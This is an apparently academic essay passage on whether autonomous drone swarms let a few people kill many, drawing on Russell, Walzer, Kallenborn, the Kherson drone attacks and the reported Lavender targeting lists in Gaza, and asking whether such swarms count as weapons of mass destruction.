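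Handling still sets a limit, which in this example is about a thousand times higher than the one set by human attention. It would rise further if machines did the charging and loading. The 200 handlers may also not know what the drones are for, which would make them less likely to object than 200 riflemen. I think the scale argument can survive if its second step is weakened to the claim that autonomy removes the limit set by human attention.

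In 2020 campaigners for a ban estimated the cost of such an attack. They supposed that factories could make small armed drones for about $100 each. If half of the drones succeeded, each death would cost $200, which they doubled to $400 to cover delivery. At that rate, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. They compared this with nuclear warheads, which cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each after billions in development.

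All the inputs are guesses. The $100 was a forecast for mass production, and the success rate and the doubling were round numbers. The calculation also assumes that no two drones kill the same person, and that the last thousand succeed as often as the first thousand, although by then people would have gone indoors and others would be shooting at the drones. If a unit costs $1,000 and one in twenty succeeds, the same method gives $40,000 a death and $4 billion for the whole attack, which most states could afford but most terrorist groups could not. Others doubted that anything like it would happen. A commentary published by CNAS (2017) described *Slaughterbots*, a short film about such attacks that Russell had helped to make, as "very much science fiction".

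Even if the $400 figure is right, it is a poor measure of what worries Russell. A bullet costs far less but needs somebody to fire it, while the $400 buys a death without that person. The campaigners' definition of a weapon of mass destruction reflects this worry, since it covers any weapon that lets one person directly kill many people without much support, such as an army. Jones uses nearly the same test. The definition is unusual because it depends on the number of deaths per participant, regardless of how the weapon kills. Anyone who accepts it has already accepted much of the scale argument.

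### Growth without a threshold

Russell also argues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, crediting others with the idea, that conflicts fought with such weapons could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any identifiable threshold. Nuclear weapons have an obvious threshold, because everybody would see that the war had changed once any nuclear weapon was used. Governments can therefore decide in advance what they would do if an enemy crossed that line, and the enemy knows it. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thought the superpowers had never started on the step-by-step nuclear escalation their strategists described, and probably never would, because of what lay at the end of it.

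An attack with 1,100 drones looks much like yesterday's attack with 1,000. The attacker never does anything visibly different in kind, so other states never get a clear signal to step in, and a government that tolerated the last increase will struggle to explain why it objects to this one.

Ordinary wars also grow gradually. Conflicts fought with rifles and artillery have often gone from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without a clear threshold in between. But an army that wants to kill a hundred times as many people usually has to call up more soldiers, and its neighbours notice. If a few people can do it by releasing more of their stored weapons, that warning disappears too. It seems to me that Russell's claim is mainly about this loss of warning, since gradual growth is not new.

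One advantage of smooth growth is that an attacker can stop at ten deaths, whereas nobody can drop a small part of a bomb that destroys a city. The nuclear line may also be less firm than it was. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan describes new American warheads that are far more accurate than Cold War ones and can explode with a fraction of the force. He says strategists need to debate whether these warheads make nuclear use more likely.

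### Whether scale can make a difference of kind

A critic can reply that ten thousand wrongs are only ten thousand times as bad as one. The parity argument strengthens this objection. If machine selection adds no wrong to a single strike, it adds none to ten thousand strikes, and the large attack is bad only in the familiar way that ten thousand deaths are bad.

This works only if the harm divides into equal shares, one for each strike, and some harms don't. One boat taking a day's catch barely changes a fish stock, but ten thousand boats can wipe it out, even though no single boat's catch causes a small collapse of its own.

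The destruction of a people seems to be a harm of this sort. Luban (2018), in *Group Rights, Group Intentions, and the Value of Groups*, discusses the philosopher Berel Lang's view that genocide is the murder of a group, in addition to the murder of the individuals in it. The 1948 Genocide Convention refers to an intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part", and Luban agrees with Lang that the part must be substantial. An American statute defines a substantial part as one whose loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within its nation. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the massacre at Srebrenica was genocide, because killing the Muslim males and expelling the women made a viable Muslim community there impossible. In 2017 a trial chamber of the same tribunal held that the Muslim victims in six other municipalities were not a substantial part of the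 Bosnian Muslims. So the size of the loss helps determine which crime the killers committed in law.

Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, looks instead at what each victim loses. Genocide destroys the relationships, within and between generations, that give people an identity and their lives meaning. Card calls this social death and thinks that body counts don't measure it. Card also holds that sterilising people or taking away their children can be genocidal, so the harm requires many victims but not many deaths. Ten thousand deaths scattered at random across a large country would not destroy any group. Some harms exist only at scale, but killing a large number of people isn't enough to cause social death.

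Genocide is also far older than drones, but a swarm might allow fewer people to commit it. *Collective action and the peculiar evil of genocide* (Wringe, 2006) traces the special evil of many genocides to collective action that expresses a collective evil will. Two people with a swarm might destroy a group without any such will. Their crime would then lack part of what, for Wringe, makes genocide worse than other mass murder, although the group would be just as thoroughly destroyed.

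It would be a mistake to rest the argument too heavily on the category of genocide. Moses argues in *Genocide as a Category Mistake* that treating genocide as the "crime of crimes" makes people less shocked by other civilian deaths, such as those from blockades, the bombing of cities and drone strikes. A swarm that killed a hundred thousand people would be a catastrophe even if the killing did not count as genocide because the victims belonged to no particular group.

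Russell's concern is closer to the loss of everyone's security. He thinks autonomous weapons threaten the right to "security of person" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Luban quotes Hannah Arendt on a related point. She held that, given modern military technology and the precedent of the Holocaust, no people can feel reasonably assured of its continued existence without international legal protection.

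A man who owns a rifle and hates his neighbours gives them something to fear, but the police can probably deal with him. If autonomous drones let any small group with enough money kill thousands of people in an afternoon, everyone would live at the mercy of such groups. This would harm even people who are never attacked, and the harm would exist before any drone was launched, so it can't be measured by counting deaths.

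People share their protection from violence. The police can answer calls only while attacks are fairly rare, and beyond some point they fail everyone at once. Describing the problem as a sum of risks, with millions of people each facing a slightly higher chance of a violent death, therefore captures only part of it. This shared failure is the best case I can see for saying that scale makes a difference of kind, but it depends on small groups being able to carry out large attacks. Whether they can is a practical question that conceptual argument can't settle.

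### Walzer on nuclear weapons

The claim that a weapon can fall outside existing moral rules has a well-known precedent. Walzer wrote that "nuclear weapons explode the theory of just war" and called them the first technological innovation that does not fit within the familiar moral world.

Walzer's remark comes at the end of a chapter on deterrence, and his reason for it is a dilemma, not the number of people the bombs kill. The rules about how to fight require us to condemn even the threat to destroy cities, but the right of self-defence seems to require that threat against an enemy with the same weapons. *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) presents the dilemma as a conflict between two parts of just war theory, the rules for conduct in war and the rules for when a state may resort to it. Walzer concluded that deterrence is wrong but may be necessary for the time being, and that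 states have a duty to look for a way out.

Scale enters the argument at one step. The theologian Paul Ramsey had proposed that a state could deter its enemies by threatening only military targets, since so many civilians would die as a side effect that no sane enemy would attack. Walzer replied that anyone who designs a strategy around those deaths must accept responsibility for them, and that the word "collateral" had by then lost much of its meaning. Fisher similarly argues that the victims of a multimegaton attack on Moscow or Washington could reasonably find it "somewhat metaphysical" whether the enemy had aimed at them or at military targets in their city.

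A large enough increase in a weapon's explosive power seems to undo the moral distinction between aiming at civilians and hitting them while aiming at something else. The distinction matters a great deal with an artillery shell but hardly matters with a large enough bomb, even though nobody can say at what yield it stops mattering.

Others argue that the ordinary rules still apply to nuclear weapons. *The Gordian Knot* (2013) holds that they "require no special morality", because we need only ask whether it is right to kill innocent people unnecessarily. CSIS's *Nuclear Weapons and the Just War Tradition* argues that their far greater destructive power does not automatically rule out using them within just war limits. Sagan notes that the United States has since declared that distinction and proportionality apply to all its nuclear plans, and he wants deterrence to threaten an enemy's armed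 forces and leaders instead of its cities. Yet he sides with Walzer against Ramsey's proposal, saying that damage a state relies on for deterrence can't count as collateral.

The critics may well be right about small and accurate warheads. Walzer acknowledged this when he wrote that nuclear weapons kept at very low levels would not differ much from conventional ones, and that there would be no reason to use them. His argument still looks strong against bombs that destroy cities.

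Walzer's argument is harder to apply to drones. A swarm could in principle kill soldiers and leave civilians alone, so its size does not make it harder to distinguish between them. Using it to massacre civilians would clearly violate the ordinary rules. States would face Walzer's dilemma only if the sole way to deter a swarm were to threaten the enemy's population with something equally terrible. His argument helps to show that scale *can* make a difference of kind, but it gives little reason to think that it does so with drones.

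Autonomy combined with scale may give a few people a new kind of power, and step 4 needs a reason why that power is bad. The need for many willing participants also holds back people with a just cause. A small country under invasion, for example, might welcome weapons that spared it from conscripting every adult. One could reply that people are more willing to defend their country than to massacre strangers, so the need for participants should hinder massacres more than defense. If so, removing that need helps murderers more than defenders. But this claim about how people behave could be false of a society that hates the strangers enough.

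### Autonomy as the cause and scale as the harm

In the Breaking Defense interview *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, Russell objects to full autonomy because it would make weapons of mass destruction cheap and easy to multiply. He also says that he is "not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks". A tank costs about $9 million, and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city. His remark about tanks can make him sound like the people who conclude that the problem is scale rather than autonomy. But on his view autonomy is the cause and scale is the harm, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real problem.

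Two people with 10,000 drones can use only a few at a time if a person has to choose every target. If they have just one drone, they can do no more damage than a missile crew, even if it selects its own targets. The danger appears only when they have both many drones and autonomous targeting. It depends more on deaths per participant than on the number of weapons, since 10,000 drones with 10,000 pilots would be frightening for the same reasons as any army.

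The choice between scale and autonomy is still only partly a false one. A large bomb can kill a city's people without selecting any of them, so mass killing does not require autonomy. Anyone who thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to select whom to kill will also object to a single autonomous drone.

The autonomy in step 1 is also broader than target selection. It requires only that nobody has to attend to each weapon after launch. Suppose that two people obtain a list of 10,000 names and send a drone after each person on it. Like the soldier with the guided missile, they have chosen exactly whom to attack, and the drones only have to find those people. On the interpretation that the chair of the CCW group gave, these drones might not count as autonomous weapons. Yet the attack needs no more people than one in which the drones work from a description, and it is no less dangerous. Machine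 selection is one way to free people from attending to each weapon, and probably the most useful one in war, where attackers seldom know their targets' names in advance.

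## Large scale without autonomy, and autonomy without large scale

If machine selection is only one way to free people from attending to each weapon, there should be large attacks in which people chose the targets and small ones in which machines did. There are many of both. The table sorts some real cases by whether a machine selects the targets and whether the use is large, meaning that it involves many weapons or kills many people.

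| | A person selects the targets | A machine selects the targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small use | A guided missile fired at one soldier | A warship's defence gun, a radar-hunting drone |
| Large use | Piloted drones in Ukraine, nuclear weapons, and (at least nominally) the target lists in Gaza | Minefields, sensor-fuzed munitions |

Most of the controversy has been about the large-scale weapons in the bottom row. This is weak support for the view that only scale matters, because people object to minefields and nuclear bombs for quite different reasons, and the top row contains few weapons that select people as targets.

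### Piloted drones around Kherson

Since July 2024, Russian drone pilots on the left bank of the Dnipro have been attacking civilians across the river in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025) documents attacks in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. The investigators interviewed 91 people and established where 124 videos of attacks came from. The pilots mostly flew modified commercial drones that drop explosives. They struck ambulances and people who were walking, cycling, waiting for a bus or repairing a roof. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

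The Commission concluded that the individual attacks were war crimes because the pilots intentionally aimed at civilians. It found that the attacks also amounted to murder as a crime against humanity because they were widespread, systematic and organised. Its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025) extends the affected area to more than 300 kilometres and cites local authorities' count of over 200 dead and over 2,000 injured. In that report, the Commission also found that the attacks amounted to forcible transfer, another crime against humanity, because they were part of a policy to drive people from their homes. The Commission also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but could reach no conclusion without access to the territory or answers from Russia.

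All these drones had cameras, and a person watched the video and chose the victim. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. The footage later helped prove intent because it shows that the pilots could see whom they were attacking.

Human control over every strike doesn't protect civilians from a pilot who wants to kill them. This doesn't refute Sparrow or Skerker and colleagues, who think a human choice is necessary for treating an enemy rightly but don't claim it is enough. We also can't tell from the Kherson evidence how often a pilot saw a civilian and flew on, because the videos come largely from Telegram channels that celebrate the strikes.

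The case also shows that the need for pilots limits how many attacks can happen at once far more than how many can happen in a month. In August 2024 the governor of Kherson province said that about 3,300 drone attacks in thirty days had killed seven people and injured 112. That is roughly 470 attacks per death, although many may have been aimed at vehicles or buildings. According to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a small drone with an explosive payload usually flies for only about 15 minutes. Even if each attack took an hour of a pilot's time, 14 pilots working eight hours a day could have carried out all 3,300 in the thirty days, but carrying them all out at once would have taken 3,300 pilots.

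Needing a pilot for every drone in flight therefore limits how many attacks can happen at once much more than how many can happen in a year. It would seriously hinder a sudden massacre but would do little to hinder a long campaign of terror.

The harm from such campaigns is growing. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026), citing UN figures, reports that they killed 418 in the first half of 2026 alone. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports another 111 deaths in July, the worst month up to then.

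In October the number fell to 68, out of at least 372 civilians killed in the war that month. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) attributes 177 of those deaths to missiles and long-range drones, and 92 to glide bombs.

### How much the drones do without a pilot

In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, T. X. Hammes argues that autonomy is the only practical way to fly thousands of drones at once. Hammes reports that Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones in 2023 and had trained 10,000 drone pilots. With one pilot per drone, at most 10,000 could have flown at once. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine is also short of soldiers and that machines increasingly hold its front line.

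Jamming creates another incentive for autonomy, because a drone whose radio signal is blocked may be lost unless it can recognise its target and carry on without the link. Some pilots avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which unspools behind it for up to 40 kilometres.

According to Choussat, people were still piloting most of the small drones directly in July 2026, by radio or cable, and leaving only the last part of the flight to AI. The pilot picks a target, and a module that costs about $500 guides the drone to it, even if the connection fails. A human still launches the strike, as with a guided missile.

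Going further is hard because the battlefield is full of decoys, camouflage and friendly troops. Choussat thinks that only people can reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a September report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, also concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator, though it helps drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming.

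Reports from later in the autumn suggest that machines are taking over more of the work. Martyshchenko's article on Ukraine's use of AI at the front is titled *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"). It quotes someone who says the AI can see a target from a kilometre away, when you may not see it yourself, and marks it with a little square. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both armies use AI-powered drones and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. In mid-November, Fuchs (2026) also wrote in *KI am Schlachtfeld* that both sides' drones increasingly fly with the help of AI.

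Phrases like "AI-powered" can refer to many capabilities, from navigating without GPS to choosing whom to kill, and none of these reports gives the number of strikes in which no person selected the target. Most likely, as of late 2026, people still select most of the targets of small drones, software points out a growing share of those targets, and some drones find and strike targets by themselves.

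The little square blurs the distinction between these cases. If software marks a soldier the pilot cannot make out, and the pilot tells the drone to attack, the pilot has approved a target that the software found.

### Approving a machine's list of names in Gaza

The best-known reports of large-scale approval come from Gaza. In *'Lavender'*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets. Reportedly, the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew that the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants.

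In an extract in Longreads (2024), one of Abraham's sources says that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

The Israeli military denied this in a statement quoted by ThePrint, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and describing the tool as a database its analysts use. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military also rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

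Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. The reported figures can still help estimate how much this kind of approval would limit an attack.

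At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could make 10,000 approvals in about 56 hours, or seven eight-hour working days, and 56 reviewers could make them in about an hour. One person could review the whole list of 37,000 in about 26 working days. If one name in ten was wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking that each target was male would have caught only the women among them.

The formula for deaths per participant can include the reviewers. If each reviewer can approve r targets in the time available, an attack with N drones needs another N/r people:

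deaths per participant = pN / (c + N/k + N/r)

As before, p is the chance that a drone kills someone, c is the number of people needed to launch the attack, and k is the number of drones one worker can prepare. In the earlier invented example, half the drones killed someone and one worker could prepare 1,000 of them, so deaths per participant could not exceed 500. The next table shows how that ceiling changes if people have eight hours to approve all the targets.

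| Human attention per target | People needed for 10,000 targets | Ceiling on deaths per participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 500 |
| 20 seconds | 7 | 295 |
| 5 minutes | 105 | 44 |
| 1 hour | 1,250 | 4 |
| A pilot for each drone, all flying at once | 10,000 | 0.5 |

A 20-second approval lowers the ceiling on scale by less than half, while an hour-long review lowers it by more than 99%. Requiring a person to approve each target therefore does little to limit scale unless the person must spend substantial time on each one.

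Deaths per participant in Gaza would have been far below these ceilings, because the bombs still needed aircraft, crews and mechanics. The lists would have saved the labour of finding people to bomb. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris, say the point of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". If they are right, a shortage of targets had been limiting the bombing, and the software removed that limit.

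The Gaza lists are also hard to place in either column of the first table. The weapons were ordinary bombs and a person authorised each strike, so they were not autonomous weapons. But if the reports are accurate, the software determined whom the army attacked in nearly every case. Anyone who thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to select whom to kill has about as much reason to object to these strikes as to an autonomous drone.

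### Ship guns and radar hunters

Warships have long carried guns that detect incoming missiles and shoot at them automatically. The Harpy, a weapon that seeks out radars, is in service in more than ten countries, according to the Atlantic Council article. These weapons have selected their own targets for decades but have attracted little protest.

This might be because armies have used few of them at a time, or because they attack missiles and radars rather than people. We can't tell which from the top row of the table, since both are true of its machine-selected examples. A better test would be a weapon that selects people but isn't used in large numbers. A single anti-personnel mine comes close, and people do object to such mines, though largely because they cannot recognise civilians and remain dangerous for years.

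The Harpy also belongs in the top row only because of how armies have used it so far. Hammes points out that crews can launch large numbers of Harpies quickly from trucks. If an army sent 500 of them over an enemy's air defences, the same weapon would belong in the bottom row. People nearby would be in more danger, since some radars stand next to homes, but attacking that many radars would still be very different from attacking 500 people.

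### Minefields and sensor-fuzed munitions

Long before drones, a few soldiers could lay thousands of mines that would kill without further human attention. Hammes calls such mines "essentially autonomous". An engineer decides how much weight sets off the detonator and a soldier decides where to bury the mine, but nobody then chooses the individual victims.

Unlike a piloted attack, a mine cannot be stopped by a commander's order. During a temporary local ceasefire in October 2026, for example, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region but continued to record casualties from mines.

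Armies can also combine drones with mines. Residents and local officials told the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine that Russian drones had been dropping mines in settlements around Kherson and on the roads between them. In November 2024, a local official stepped on a mine while helping to evacuate two men injured by a drone, and lost the lower part of her leg.

A minefield contains many weapons but does not necessarily cause many deaths. Mines stay where they are, so people who know about a field can go around it, and 10,000 mines that need no attention may kill nobody for years. Deaths per participant can then be zero. A drone does not have this limit because it can fly to its victims.

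The main objections to mines apply even to a single one, but large numbers can cause a further harm. A village can fence off one mine and go on farming, but thousands of mines may leave it with no usable land.

Hammes argues that a mine with sensors designed to distinguish combatants from civilians is less likely to hurt civilians than one that explodes under anybody. That seems right if whoever lays the mine wants to spare civilians. But the same ability would also help someone who wanted to target civilians, as Russell said of drones.

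Sensor-fuzed munitions search for targets, but only briefly and within a small area. The American CBU-97 bomb releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four small warheads. Each of the 40 warheads scans the ground for the heat of a vehicle and fires if it detects one. Warheads that find nothing are meant to destroy themselves. One aircrew can thus attack dozens of vehicles in a single pass without choosing any of them individually.

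But the crew usually knows what is there. If they drop the bomb on a particular column of tanks, the sensors determine only which tanks in that column get hit. On the CCW group chair's interpretation, such an attack might not involve an autonomous weapon, because the attackers have already determined a specific group of targets.

These munitions are a useful comparison because they are numerous and select their own targets, but the targets they look for are vehicles. Much of the protest against them has been about their being cluster munitions, and the treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts some sensor-fuzed types. This suggests that people aren't very troubled by large numbers of weapons that select their own targets, as long as the targets are tanks.

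### Nuclear weapons, and what autonomy adds

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed people on a large scale without a machine selecting any of them. It had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945, or about 6,000 to 12,000 for each of the twelve men aboard the aircraft. If we also count the roughly 130,000 people who worked on the atomic bomb project at its height, the figure falls to about one death per person or less.

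Autonomy is therefore not necessary for a few people at the point of attack to kill a great many. It isn't sufficient either, since a ship's gun has autonomy and so, in effect, does a minefield that nobody enters. But autonomy can be an essential part of one way for a few people to kill many. The philosopher J. L. Mackie illustrated this kind of cause with a short circuit that burns down a house. Short circuits don't always start fires, and houses burn down for other reasons, but given everything else in place, this house would not have burned down without the short circuit.

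An attack with many small drones at once requires a large stock of drones that can reach people and a way to use them without a pilot for each. Machine selection is one such way, but even here it is not strictly necessary, because a ready-made list of names or a series of 20-second approvals would work nearly as well.

Autonomous drones could let a few attackers kill very many people and choose which ones. Neither nuclear bombs nor piloted drones allow both. A nuclear bomb kills soldiers and children alike, along with anyone the attacker would have preferred to spare, and it ruins the city. A drone pilot can choose whom to kill, as the pilots around Kherson did, but can fly only one drone at a time.

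An army could use this ability to attack the soldiers in a town and leave the residents alone. A government could use it to empty a territory that it wants to keep. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russia was using piloted drones to drive civilians out of areas along the Dnipro. A large number of drones that needed no pilots might be very effective for that purpose, while a nuclear bomb would be a poor tool for it.

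In mid-2026, humans still had to tell friend from enemy under camouflage, but Choussat cites a remark from Ukraine's Azov brigade that attackers who are indifferent to civilian deaths can strike whatever is moving. A drone used this way can tell a person from a wall but doesn't select among people. It would destroy less of the city than a bomb would, but it would be no better at sparing people in the street.

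## Whether drone swarms could be weapons of mass destruction

The term "weapon of mass destruction" has never meant only nuclear weapons, and governments have never agreed on what else it means. Drone swarms might therefore count, even though no drone attack so far has come close to killing as many people as a nuclear bomb.

### What the label means and why it matters

The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted the best-known definition of weapons of mass destruction in 1948. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), it covers atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other weapons listed. TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reports that an American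 adviser, Franklin Lindsay, proposed a definition that named no weapons and covered any invention that could do as much harm as a great natural disaster, such as a flood or a famine.

Radioactive material weapons did not exist in 1948, and in 1990 the UN still knew of nobody who had produced any. So a weapon can count as a weapon of mass destruction before anyone has built it. How destructive it must be to count as "comparable" is less clear. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), the security analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that some biological toxins have mostly been used to assassinate individuals. If matching that were enough, a handgun would qualify. The commission surely meant something more destructive, but a gas attack and an atomic bomb differ widely in destructiveness.

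Kallenborn cites a review by Seth Carus that found twenty definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, some specify an effect such as killing large numbers of people, and some do both. A list is easy to apply but gives no basis for adding new weapons. Defining the term by effect solves that problem but is too broad, because it includes the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings in 2001. Carus thought the UN definition should be authoritative.

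The label "weapon of mass destruction" has some legal force. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may put nuclear weapons "and other weapons of mass destruction", and neither defines the phrase. If the phrase covers drone swarms, a navy could not station a swarm of armed underwater drones on the ocean floor. But this would not protect cities, since neither treaty limits what states do on land. States banned chemical and biological weapons through separate treaties that name them.

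Kallenborn thinks the label's political effects would matter more. He wants the United States to declare that some swarms are weapons of mass destruction, which he thinks would help build norms against them and bring them under existing efforts to stop the spread of such weapons. As evidence that people treat weapons of mass destruction differently, he cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll about the Syrian civil war. Only 17% of Americans thought the United States should get involved militarily, but 63% supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

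That poll asked about chemical weapons by name, and they have carried a stigma since the First World War. People might not react the same way to drones, which they have seen on the news for years, even if officials reclassified them.

### Kallenborn's case

Kallenborn doesn't try to settle the definition. He asks why people set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart in the first place, and finds three reasons. They can do far more harm than other weapons. They raise special moral objections, largely because their users cannot keep the harm away from civilians. And they work in unusual ways, through disease, poison or radiation. Drones kill by ordinary means, so swarms don't share the third feature, but Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms share the other two:

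1. An army can keep adding drones to a swarm until it could kill more people than any threshold for "mass destruction", whether that is one thousand deaths or many more.
2. Nobody can direct thousands of drones one by one, so a swarm that large will probably have to select its own targets.
3. Machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians.
4. So a very large swarm would be both enormously harmful and indiscriminate, like the weapons already in the category.

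Being able to add drones until a swarm could kill any number of people is not enough to show that the swarm is a weapon of mass destruction. An army can add rifles in the same way, and nobody calls a rifle a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn answers, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, that the size of a swarm is much less limited. Rifles are limited partly by the supply of people to carry them, so his premise seems to depend on the number of deaths per participant. Coordination matters less, since ten thousand autonomous drones that never communicate might kill just as many people. Kallenborn accepts that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify as a weapon of mass destruction.

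Kallenborn also had very little evidence. The only case he found of many drones attacking together was in January 2018, when 13 crude drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all. A group that claimed responsibility said the attack had destroyed a missile launcher worth $400 million, and Kallenborn could find no independent confirmation.

The third step is the most important for the moral argument, and Kallenborn states it in two ways. The article calls swarms "inherently" unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians, while the longer study says they will be indiscriminate "in the near term". The difference matters because swarms may get better at recognising civilians as their software improves, whereas poison gas will always go where the wind takes it.

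The danger to civilians also depends on where the swarm is. Kallenborn notes that a gun turret that picks its own targets threatens hardly anyone on the Antarctic sea ice, but that if it were on wheels, it might reach a research station. A swarm far out at sea is less likely to mistake civilians for targets, because fewer civilians are there and warships look quite different from fishing boats.

In 2020, Kallenborn wrote that telling soldiers from civilians reliably might require near-human artificial intelligence, which he thought unlikely in the near future, if it ever came. He quoted a 2012 remark by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that machines might manage some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. That forecast now looks much too cautious. Software on Ukrainian drones already marks targets that their pilots can't make out, and *Autonomous Systems Wage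 War*, an account of the war in 2025, quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying, "You set the target and they do the rest."

But finding a person is much easier than judging whether the law allows an attack on that person. The same account describes Russian soldiers surrendering in June 2025 to a Ukrainian ground robot carrying explosives, while drones overhead filmed them holding up cardboard signs. Anyone watching the video understands the signs, but a machine trained only to detect Russian uniforms would have identified the soldiers as valid targets. So Kallenborn's third step is out of date on detection, but what it says about context still looks right in late 2026.

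### Selective or indiscriminate

Russell fears nearly the opposite, that swarms will be able to pick out one group of civilians. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), he adds that a swarm could control a city the size of New York by killing a small, carefully chosen fraction of its people and then staying to threaten everyone else. The buildings and factories would survive, which is close to what a conqueror wants. A swarm used this way would affect as large an area as a nuclear weapon but kill far fewer people, and the death toll would leave out most of the harm.

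Kallenborn and Russell agree about most things on the podcast, but their reasons conflict. Kallenborn classes drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they cannot tell people apart, while Russell fears that they can pick out the members of one group and kill only them. It is hard to see how a swarm that cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer could do that.

The conflict is only partial, because a swarm that is far too inaccurate for lawful war might still be accurate enough for persecution. An army that wants to obey the law has to worry about every farmer with a rifle and every wounded soldier, while a regime that wants to destroy a minority may not care if one victim in ten belongs to the majority. Persecutors can also choose targets by visible features, whereas recognizing that someone is wounded, surrendering or taking part in the fighting often depends on context. Kallenborn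 grants that ethnic markers are often visible, that machines may be able to detect them, and that this could attract the most ruthless states.

| What the machine can recognise | Kallenborn's charge that swarms are indiscriminate | Russell's fear of selective killing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person, as opposed to a wall | True | Does not yet apply |
| Visible features, with many mistakes | True | Applies, though many others would die too |
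| Soldiers and civilians, almost without mistakes | False | At its strongest |

If machine recognition keeps improving, Kallenborn's moral reason for calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction will no longer apply. He says that a swarm whose targets humans select is morally no different from any other long-range munition, and the same would presumably be true of a swarm that recognised targets as well as humans do. Russell's reason is likely to remain valid for longer, because on his view the same improvement makes swarms more dangerous in the hands of anyone who wants to kill civilians.

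Better control could also make people more willing to use such a weapon. Kallenborn says on the podcast that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they might harm the wrong people, including their own side. Choussat argues that a biological weapon is a poor deterrent for the same reason, whereas a swarm could besiege a city without spreading beyond it.

But selectivity fits the UN definition badly, because the definition compares weapons by their destructive effect, and a weapon that spares most people and all the buildings is less destructive in that sense. Russell may have identified the graver danger but a weaker reason to call drone swarms weapons of mass destruction.

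### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

Selective killing is also what most people remember from *Slaughterbots*, the film that Russell helped make and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. In the film's near future, tiny drones find and kill particular people. *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (Weaver 2017) describes a scene in which they attack the US Senate and kill senators on only one side of the aisle. According to Kallenborn, the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

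The commentary that called it science fiction, CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), was by Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre accepted that the technology existed. What he disputed, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, were four assumptions about how people would use it and respond to it:

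- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Small drones already had countermeasures, some of them very simple.

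The scale argument doesn't need all four assumptions, though the film may. The third and fourth concern terrorists, so they don't matter if a government turns a swarm on its own people. The first is stronger than necessary, because drones that a government bought to use against soldiers could also kill civilians. The second is too, because a swarm could kill thousands of people in a place without defences even if defences worked elsewhere.

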